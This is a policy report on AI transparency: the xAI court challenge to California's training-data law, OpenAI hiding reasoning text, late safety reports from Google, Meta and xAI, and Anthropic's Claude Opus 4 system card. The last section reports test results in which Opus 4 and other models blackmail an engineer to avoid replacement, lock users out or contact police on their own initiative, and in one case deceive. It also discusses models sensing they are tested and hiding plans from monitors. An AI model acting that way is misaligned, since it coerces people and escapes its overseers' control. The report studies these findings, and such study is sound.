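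In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified one. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. The difficulty of describing a secret in a public complaint only partly excuses this omission, because courts often accept such details under seal.

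The free-speech claim was closer. Its outcome depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would need a compelling reason for the rule and would have to fit the rule tightly to that reason.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule has to directly advance a substantial public interest without being more extensive than necessary.
- The most lenient test generally lets governments require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information.

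Bernal thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law. PPC Land reports that he left open whether the state was demanding more than it needed.

xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They also had a question for the other side. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information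 ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

The appeal is about temporary relief, so it may not settle the constitutional questions. But a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an organisation supporting California, told Transformer he expected the courts to lean towards the state.

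### What companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data without suing. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It says collection began in about 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad categories. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as general, especially OpenAI's.

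He also notes that AB 2013 doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be. If California accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI will have a much harder time arguing that the law forces it to reveal valuable secrets, but the public will also learn very little. OpenAI had already disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4 was trained on public and licensed data, and the new categories add only moderately to that.

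The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission released a template in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before August 2025.

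| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of datasets, in a high-level summary | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily scraped domains |
| Size | Number of data points, with ranges allowed for changing datasets | Broad ranges for each type of data |
| Copyright | Whether the data includes protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it | Whether the developer licensed data, and how it respects copyright holders' opt-outs |
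| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Which commercially available models generated it |
| List of individual works | No | No |

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained its model on her drawings. From OpenAI's California summary, she would learn only that it used public material, which she probably already assumed. Under the EU template, she could check whether the website that hosts her portfolio is listed. If it's a popular site, she might find it and have good reason to ask further questions. If she posts her work only on a small personal site, that site will almost certainly fall outside the top 10%, so its absence from the list won't show whether her drawings were used.

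The template also protects trade secrets to some extent, by letting developers say much less about data they license privately than about data they scrape. This distinction seems sensible, because a company may have paid for an exclusive collection, while competitors can usually scrape the same public websites.

### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for a model's reasoning text. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which OpenAI had trained to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI credited that training for much stronger results in mathematics, science and programming, but showed customers only a summary of the reasoning. The company's reasons, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

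OpenAI gave monitoring as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning from customers. It wanted the model to reason freely, even if the text was offensive or alarming, so that staff could see what it was considering. If customers could read all of this text, the company might feel pressure to train the model to write more politely, which could teach it to hide bad plans.

The risk is real, but a developer can show reasoning text to customers without training the model on it, by filtering the text afterwards. OpenAI began doing something similar in February 2025 with a later model, o3-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) reports that the model reviewed its raw chain of thought, removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas before customers saw it. If filtering can deal with unsafe content, safety doesn't explain why customers couldn't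 see the rest word for word. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer at the time, gave a more direct reason: "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation".

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is more effective when those outputs include reasoning text. If a competitor sees only a strong model's answers to 100,000 difficult problems, it can train its own model to give those answers. If it also sees the reasoning, it can train its model to break a problem into steps, check a result and abandon a bad approach. The competitor pays only for the queries, not for the research that produced the original model.

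In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. The same month, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot easily verify their claims because only the company making the claim has the full account records.

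Anthropic reported that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such a reconstruction may differ from the original chain of thought, but a competitor might still find it useful for training. If Anthropic is right, hiding the raw reasoning probably makes distillation harder and less effective without preventing it.

### What outside researchers lose

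Researchers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can't properly test its faithfulness by planting a hint. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summary may have dropped it. TechCrunch reports that OpenAI's earlier summaries were sometimes wrong. DeepSeek's R1 displayed its full reasoning, which made it easier to study. But conclusions about R1 may not apply to o1, so researchers can end up knowing most about models that fewer people use.

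Trying to get around the restriction can also be risky. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers who probe a model for flaws may lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies to protect such research.

When OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, the text still existed, so the company could monitor it and could decide at any time to show it to an auditor. Astra presented a different problem because it wrote less of its reasoning down. When a model solves a problem without writing anything, there is no text to monitor or hand over. A developer can reveal hidden reasoning by changing its policy, but getting a model to write its reasoning down may require training it differently.

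Company secrecy and model opacity can look the same to outsiders. A customer who sees a two-line summary of the model's reasoning can't tell whether the model wrote two lines or twenty pages. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for outsiders to notice when models become more opaque, and they have to rely on the developer to report it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### How strong the trade-secret defence is

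Bommasani and colleagues propose a useful test for claims of trade secrecy. If a developer's competitors already know something, the developer can tell the public with little or no harm to its competitive position. They also argue that AI developers' practices are so immature that companies could disclose considerably more without giving up much privacy, security or commercial advantage.

Much of the information about training data probably passes this test. If every large developer uses the same collection of web pages, naming it reveals little that competitors couldn't have guessed. But if a company uses nine standard sources and one that nobody else has considered, a complete list would reveal the unusual one. xAI made a similar argument on appeal, claiming that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

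This objection is reasonable against a complete list, but less persuasive if the developer leaves out the tenth source and says that something has been omitted. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from their public safety documents. But the company decides what to redact, at least at first, so someone else needs the power to check the redactions.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects more broadly in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming trade secrecy over personal data and copyrighted material it obtained from other people. This objection has some moral force, but a selection can be valuable even if every item in it is public or belongs to someone else, just as a recipe can be a trade secret although anyone can buy the ingredients. A stronger argument is that the people whose work or data is in the collection have their own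 interest in knowing about it, which a company's commercial interest doesn't automatically outweigh.

The test can also help reveal a company's motives. For example, several developers might have used the same pirate library and know that their competitors did too. That information would be nearly worthless as a trade secret but still valuable to authors. If a company withholds something its whole industry knows, it is more likely to fear lawsuits or embarrassment than competition. But outsiders often don't know what the industry knows, so they can't always tell which motive applies.

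Competitors don't already have a model's raw reasoning text and could use it directly, so trade secrecy is a fairly strong reason not to show every customer the full chain of thought. It is a much weaker reason not to publish a few hundred examples from safety tests. If rivals really needed millions of exchanges to copy Claude, a small sample would give them very little. The main difficulty is that a developer could choose flattering examples, so it would be better for someone outside the company to pick them at random.

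### The case against compulsory disclosure

Some investors accept that transparency is valuable but argue that laws requiring it would hurt small companies. Perault makes this case for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *AI Model Facts*. A large developer may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none, so the same paperwork takes up much more of the startup's time. Different requirements in each state would add to this burden, which may eventually leave the market with fewer competitors. Perault also suggests that some rules about copyrighted training data seem designed to influence ongoing lawsuits.

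The concern about small companies is legitimate because AB 2013 has no size exemption, and a three-person company that substantially modifies someone else's model may struggle to describe data it has never seen. But this is mainly an argument for exempting small developers or simplifying their forms, as the EU does with its shorter list of domains. It gives OpenAI or xAI little reason to stay silent. The suspicion about lawsuits, even if correct, doesn't show that disclosure would be unfair, since a clear record would benefit companies that used data legally and only take an unfair advantage from those that didn't.

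Perault proposes instead that developers publish a short fact sheet with each new base model. It could include the release date, the training data's cutoff date, the supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, and results on standard benchmarks. The fact sheet would cost developers little and would probably be useful to customers, but it mostly covers information companies already like to publish. The public would learn almost nothing from it about where the data came from or what a model wrote while reasoning. Perault would leave any further disclosure to voluntary competition between developers, but the low scores in the Transparency Index suggest that this competition is often weak.

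### Access for auditors only

Developers can share some information with selected outsiders without making it public. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions a plan to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise OpenAI on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest that some information could go only to a government agency or a certified independent auditor, provided that the recipient can keep it secure.

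An auditor could search a company's complete training dataset for test questions, illegal images or dangerous biological information without publishing a list of sources. The auditor could also answer individual queries, such as whether the data included a particular novel. A company afraid of copyright claims might resist this, because confirming that the novel was included would help the novelist's lawyers just as much as a public list would. Confidential access protects trade secrets well, but it can protect a company from liability only by keeping the people it harmed uninformed.

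Reasoning text is better suited to restricted access. An auditor could read a random sample on the developer's own computers, so that nobody could copy millions of examples. Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, suggests that outsiders can learn a lot this way. The auditor could also test whether the reasoning is faithful if it could write its own prompts and see the unfiltered results.

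A developer that chooses its auditor and controls what the auditor publishes can pick a friendly one or prevent an unfriendly one from describing what it found. A small group of auditors may also miss problems that a larger public would notice. Bommasani and colleagues often favour public disclosure because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are frequently the first to identify harm from a technology.

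A law could require access and set the auditor's powers, but courts might still object even if the reports were confidential. Perault points out that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a case about children's safety online, the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment limits what companies can be made to disclose even when only the government sees it. A requirement to disclose factual records of training data is easier to defend than one for the subjective risk assessments at issue in that case. Even so, a developer could challenge a confidential audit as compelled speech, using some of the same arguments xAI is making against a public summary.

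## Late and missing safety reports: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4

Courts may limit what governments can force AI developers to disclose, so it matters whether developers keep their voluntary promises. In 2025, Google, Meta and xAI each released a major model with a safety report that was late, thin or missing, although all three had promised to be open about their models' risks. Critics complained each time, and all three companies later published more, though Meta did so only about a newer model. It is much harder to show that the complaints led the companies to publish more.

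### What the companies had promised

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, and to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its risks. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

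The commitments are voluntary, set no deadline for a report and don't define "deployment". They also cover only "frontier" models, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced ones.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes a more specific promise that Google made at the White House in July 2023. Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities if Google could responsibly disclose them.

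Meta's safety framework, like the Seoul definition, covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months, but had not produced one when it released Grok 4 in July.

### The three releases

| Model | Public release | First safety report | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Dangerous-capability results on 28 April, after 34 days |
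| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Short model card, by 9 April 2025 | 4 days at most | No technical report |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Model cards for later versions |

Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat rival models by "meaningful margins", but launched it without a safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests. But as TIME points out, Google had made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users days before she spoke.

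The first version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists dangerous-capability tests among the evaluations but doesn't give their results. Some of the other results are hard to interpret. For example, the model's text answers broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro's did, but the card doesn't give the rate for either model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager".

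The expanded card of 28 April was much better. It had 17 pages, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts eight of them on the most severe risks. The version that Google DeepMind updated on 9 May reports that the March model solved 75 of 76 easy cyberattack challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the capability levels it considers dangerous, but the model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the dangerous level as an early warning. The company planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People had been using the model for at least a month before the public could learn that it had reached the alert threshold.

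Meta published Llama 4's model card quickly, but Kahn and Nolan compare it in length and detail to Google's first card, which Bankston had found thin. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, quotes a passage from the card in which Meta describes testing with adversarial prompts and names three priorities: child safety, cyberattacks, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Outsiders can learn from this passage what Meta tested for, but they would also need to know the results.

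Meta never followed the card with a technical report, as the Transparency Index team noted. In January 2026, nine months after the release, outsiders compiled scattered public material about the models' design and training into *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which states that it is not an official Meta publication. The Seoul commitments don't specifically call for a technical report, so its absence is not a clear breach. A late report would have had limited value, because Meta could not have recalled the weights if the report had revealed a danger. But outsiders could test Llama 4 more freely than Gemini or Grok.

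xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report at all. Fortune (2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint and, as Futurism reports, pointed out that other developers, including DeepSeek, customarily publish such information. Both critics worked for companies that compete with xAI, and OpenAI had itself published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late that February. But anyone could check whether xAI had published a report, so their possible bias matters little here.

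xAI's model card for Grok 4 carries the date 20 August. TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had published no safety report for the model, so either the magazine missed the card or it went online after the date it carries. The delay was at least six weeks in either case.

### Releases that don't count

A company can avoid keeping a voluntary promise, without openly breaking it, by deciding that the promise doesn't cover a particular release. Google did this by calling a model "experimental", and OpenAI did it by saying a model was "not a frontier model".

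Google argued that its report wasn't late yet because the report was due when the model was deployed, and an experimental release didn't count as deployment. This argument makes little sense for a model that anyone can use for free, because a person planning a cyberattack can misuse an experimental model just as easily as a finished one. It would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred volunteers who know the product is unfinished and whom the company can easily monitor.

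Google's documents also suggest that the label had little to do with the model itself. The card of 16 April describes a "Preview" model, but Google explains in a footnote to the May version that this was the "Experimental" model from March under a new name. A model might also never lose the experimental label. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of these documents, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a note that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

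OpenAI used the other argument in April 2025 for not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1. It reasoned that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. This fits the Seoul definition fairly well, but it shows a weakness in the definition, which classifies models by how they compare with their strongest contemporaries rather than by how dangerous they are.

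Suppose a company's best model scored 60 on a test of hacking ability last year, and the company published a full report on it. This year its best model scores 80, and a cheaper new one scores 70. The cheaper model is more capable than anything the company sold last year, but it isn't at the frontier, so it needs no report. GPT-4.1 was in roughly this position. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level that would have stopped its release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

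A company has a fair reason to exempt some models, since running a full set of dangerous-capability tests on every minor update would be expensive and probably pointless. But a company that exempts its own model could publish a page explaining which earlier tests still apply and why. Bankston raised a related worry about Google's plan to publish a detailed report only "once per model family". Versions trained further for a specialised purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the model the report describes.

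### The case for publishing later

Developers can argue that an early report may be wrong because they keep testing a model after its release, often change it in response to feedback, and improve the tests. Doshi described the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro partly as a way to gather feedback and improve the model before production.

The Gemini cards give this argument some support, because several figures for the March model changed between April and May:

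| Result for the March model, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rule-breaking text answers | −3.6 points | −7.0 points |
| Change in rule-breaking answers about images | −4.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Change in following instructions safely | +12.6 points | +4.3 points |

Google said it had improved its evaluations, partly to reduce false positives and false negatives. Anyone who relied on the first card would have overestimated the model's safety improvement with images and underestimated it with text.

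But Google dealt with this by publishing a revised card and warning readers not to compare the new figures directly with those in earlier cards. It could have done the same if it had published the first version on 25 March. Scientists and statistical agencies often publish provisional figures and correct them later, and users of an AI model would probably rather have a rough warning than none. Waiting for accurate results would be more defensible if Google had also delayed the model's release.

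When a company says its tests are continuing, it is also unclear which ones it had finished when it released the model. Bankston thought the gaps in Google's first card might have appeared because Google released its most powerful model before completing its safety tests, or because it had completed them and decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Doshi's statement suggests the second explanation. The May card makes this less certain, because Google explains there that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level.

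That may have been a reasonable basis for the release. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it expects the models it develops before its next regular tests to stay below the dangerous level. The prediction was correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google could have explained this reasoning in a paragraph on release day, so that outsiders could judge whether a test of the previous model was good enough.

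### What criticism changed

Google published its first card a week after Nolan and Kahn's article on the missing report, and expanded it 11 days after they reported Bankston's criticism that the card was thin. The criticism may not have prompted either step, because Google had already said that more information was coming. A week before the article appeared, Google told Fortune that a report was forthcoming, and the first card described a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon".

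Criticism may still have made Google publish sooner or include more. Google made its 2 April statement in response to questions from journalists, and nobody outside the company knows what schedule it would have followed if they hadn't asked.

The best-known criticism came too late to affect these documents. On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which about 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". In the PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they asked the company to do three things:

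- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models
- state which government agencies and outside groups test each model, and when

The lawmakers were a little unfair about the report itself. They mention only a "minimal" model card published a month after the release, although by the time they wrote, Google had published a much fuller card and, in June, a longer report. They had a stronger case on outside testing. The first card doesn't mention external testers, and the fuller one doesn't name them. The Future of Life Institute counts only half a page on external evaluations. Google had also declined to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

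When TIME asked about the letter, Google named the institute, along with Apollo Research and two other outside groups, and said that the institute had received the model only after its public release. This is the clearest effect of scrutiny in the Gemini case, because Google gave the information in reply to a direct question after previously failing to answer. The timing matters because Google stated generally that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and most readers would assume that those checks came before the release.

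In the reply TIME quotes, Google said it was meeting its commitments, but it didn't define deployment or give a timetable. It reported on its next major model much faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the release to November 2025, and Google published a separate report on severe risks the same month. Google says in the card that it includes more essential information than earlier cards to help developers who build on the model. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but so may the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

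It is also unclear whether criticism or regulation led xAI to publish its card for Grok 4. The card is dated about five weeks after Marks and Barak criticised the company, but less than three weeks after the EU's duties took effect. Criticism seems to have achieved very little for Llama 4, since Meta still published no technical report.

Google drew the most organised criticism of the three, although it eventually published the most detailed report. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group targeted Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The pressure a company faces therefore depends partly on how easily campaigners can reach it, not only on how little it discloses.

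### Reporting once the law required it

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The law's threshold is based on computing power, so a company can't exempt a model above it just because a stronger one exists.

Google, Meta and xAI have all published safety reports for newer models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes methods and results for tests on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Meta issued a Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines that report alongside other developers' system cards, and suggests judging such documents by whether an outsider can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the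 remaining risk.

Checking whether reports arrive on time is still difficult. Google's list of model cards shows only one date for each model, usually that of the latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed under 27 June 2025, so the list shows neither the late card in April nor the improvements that followed. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, is listed under 13 October, but its card may well have been available earlier. Google could list the original publication dates with almost no effort.

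Outsiders may still find a company's practices inadequate after it publishes a report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's July safety rankings. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, three months after publishing the Grok 4.20 card. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and Anthropic came first with only a C+. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful.

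The most notable alleged breach of the new law concerns an OpenAI model whose safety report was on time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) the same day. The model was the first OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. Since SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework and not to mislead the public about doing so, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

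OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The company pointed to its explanation in the system card that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously for long periods.

OpenAI's reading fits the framework's rule on misalignment reports, which mentions long autonomous work. But the rule on large-scale internal use refers to High cyber capability, so the Midas Project also had some basis for its reading. OpenAI's position would be stronger if the company had clarified the rule before it had a model that might break it. A company that interprets its own promise in the same document where it reports on compliance can easily choose the interpretation that suits its product.

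Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the complaint could not settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The Midas Project could make its argument only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework and a card to compare it with. If such complaints lead to penalties, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make future ones vaguer.

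## Claude Opus 4: what followed when a developer published an alarming result

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, which disclosed that the model would often blackmail an engineer in a test to avoid being replaced. Anthropic faced criticism for this frank report in the same year that Google, Meta and xAI faced criticism for publishing too little about their models' risks.

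### The blackmail test

The system card describes a test in which Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

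The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to senior staff. The 84% blackmail rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would threaten someone when used as an office assistant. But earlier Claude models chose blackmail less often, so the result was still a reason for concern.

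Some of the less dramatic findings were arguably more embarrassing. Early versions readily helped plan terrorist attacks when prompted, which Anthropic fixed partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out of training. Apollo Research found an early version so prone to deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic believed it had since fixed the main cause, but it had no Apollo results for the final model and relied on its own tests to conclude that the model behaved about as well as others in use.

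Opus 4 nearly always described its harmful actions openly, so Anthropic was fairly confident that it wasn't missing many subtler attempts. OpenAI couldn't be as confident about Astra, which wrote down less of its reasoning.

### Similar results from other companies' models

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a follow-up study, put 16 models from several developers in a similar situation. In one version, the model faced replacement and had a goal, promoting American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. In another, it faced replacement by a system with the same goals. Each model went through each version 100 times.

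| Model | Developer | Blackmail with a threat and a conflicting goal | Blackmail with a threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | About 0% | About 0% |

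When the testers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

The table doesn't rank the companies fairly, because Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted its prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and didn't look for the prompts that would work best on other companies' models. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model concluded it was being tested in 324 of the 500 runs and used blackmail in about 21 of those. It concluded the situation was real in 107 runs and used blackmail in about 59 of those. This suggests that artificial tests might understate the problem, although Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not match what it believes.

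The results make the earlier publicity look rather unfair. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Someone following the news in May could easily have concluded that blackmail was unique to Claude, because Anthropic was the company that had looked for it and published what it found.

### Headlines and praise

Several headlines left out the fictional setting, including Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline without mentioning that the company was invented. The headline *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) also omitted the setting, but the summary directly below it explained that the test was fictional. All three articles gave the context somewhere, but many people read only headlines. Semafor's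 seven-word headline, *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), included it.

A second result also caused a backlash. When testers gave Opus 4 control of a computer, an instruction such as "take initiative" and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes locked the users out or emailed the press and the police. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) reports that some people on social media thought the findings would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

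Goldman praised the company's openness, as did some researchers. She quoted Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at AI2, who argued that the people who most need such information are the minority trying to keep AI from causing major unintended harm. But she worried that other developers would see the reaction and disclose less.

### Accusations of marketing and regulatory capture

On 5 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a New York Times essay arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He opened it with the blackmail story and a complaint about "misleading headlines" (the opening appears in OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don’t Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*). *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Amodei thought companies' incentives to be transparent might change if no law required them to be. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian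 Cato Institute told Reason that the blackmail test was "very contrived".

Anthropic intended the test to persuade people. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". This motive is a good reason to check the method carefully, but it doesn't make the result false. Anthropic made checking easier by publishing the code for its follow-up study.

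In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, not to the blackmail test. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Clark had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature".

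Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after the accusation, Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). He pointed out that the law exempts smaller companies, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

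The exemption is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to hurt startups, though it doesn't rule out another kind of self-interest. Anthropic already published long system cards, so a law requiring safety reports would burden it little and might burden its large, less forthcoming rivals more. But that is a weak argument against the law, which would partly remove a disadvantage that candid companies have.

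Sacks criticised the blackmail study in 2026, saying in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had to revise the prompt "over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result". Anthropic had reported adjusting the prompts and closing off the alternatives, so this is a reasonable description of the method, whether or not the number is right. Sacks's claim that the AI was just following instructions is much less convincing. No prompt told the models to blackmail anyone, and when Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still high.

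Sacks added that nobody had seen such blackmail outside a test in the year since. Anthropic had also reported that it knew of no cases in real use, although AI agents did cause other kinds of real incidents in 2026.

### Whether candour cost Anthropic anything

Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of harm from publishing the result. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $7 billion by October. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the run rate was $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. That puts the year-end figure for 2025 at about $9 billion.

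These figures can't show that publishing the result cost the company nothing, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Growth from $1 billion to $9 billion in a year averages about 20% a month. At that rate, a company that lost a tenth of its revenue would recover it in less than three weeks, so even a substantial loss could go unnoticed in the annual total.

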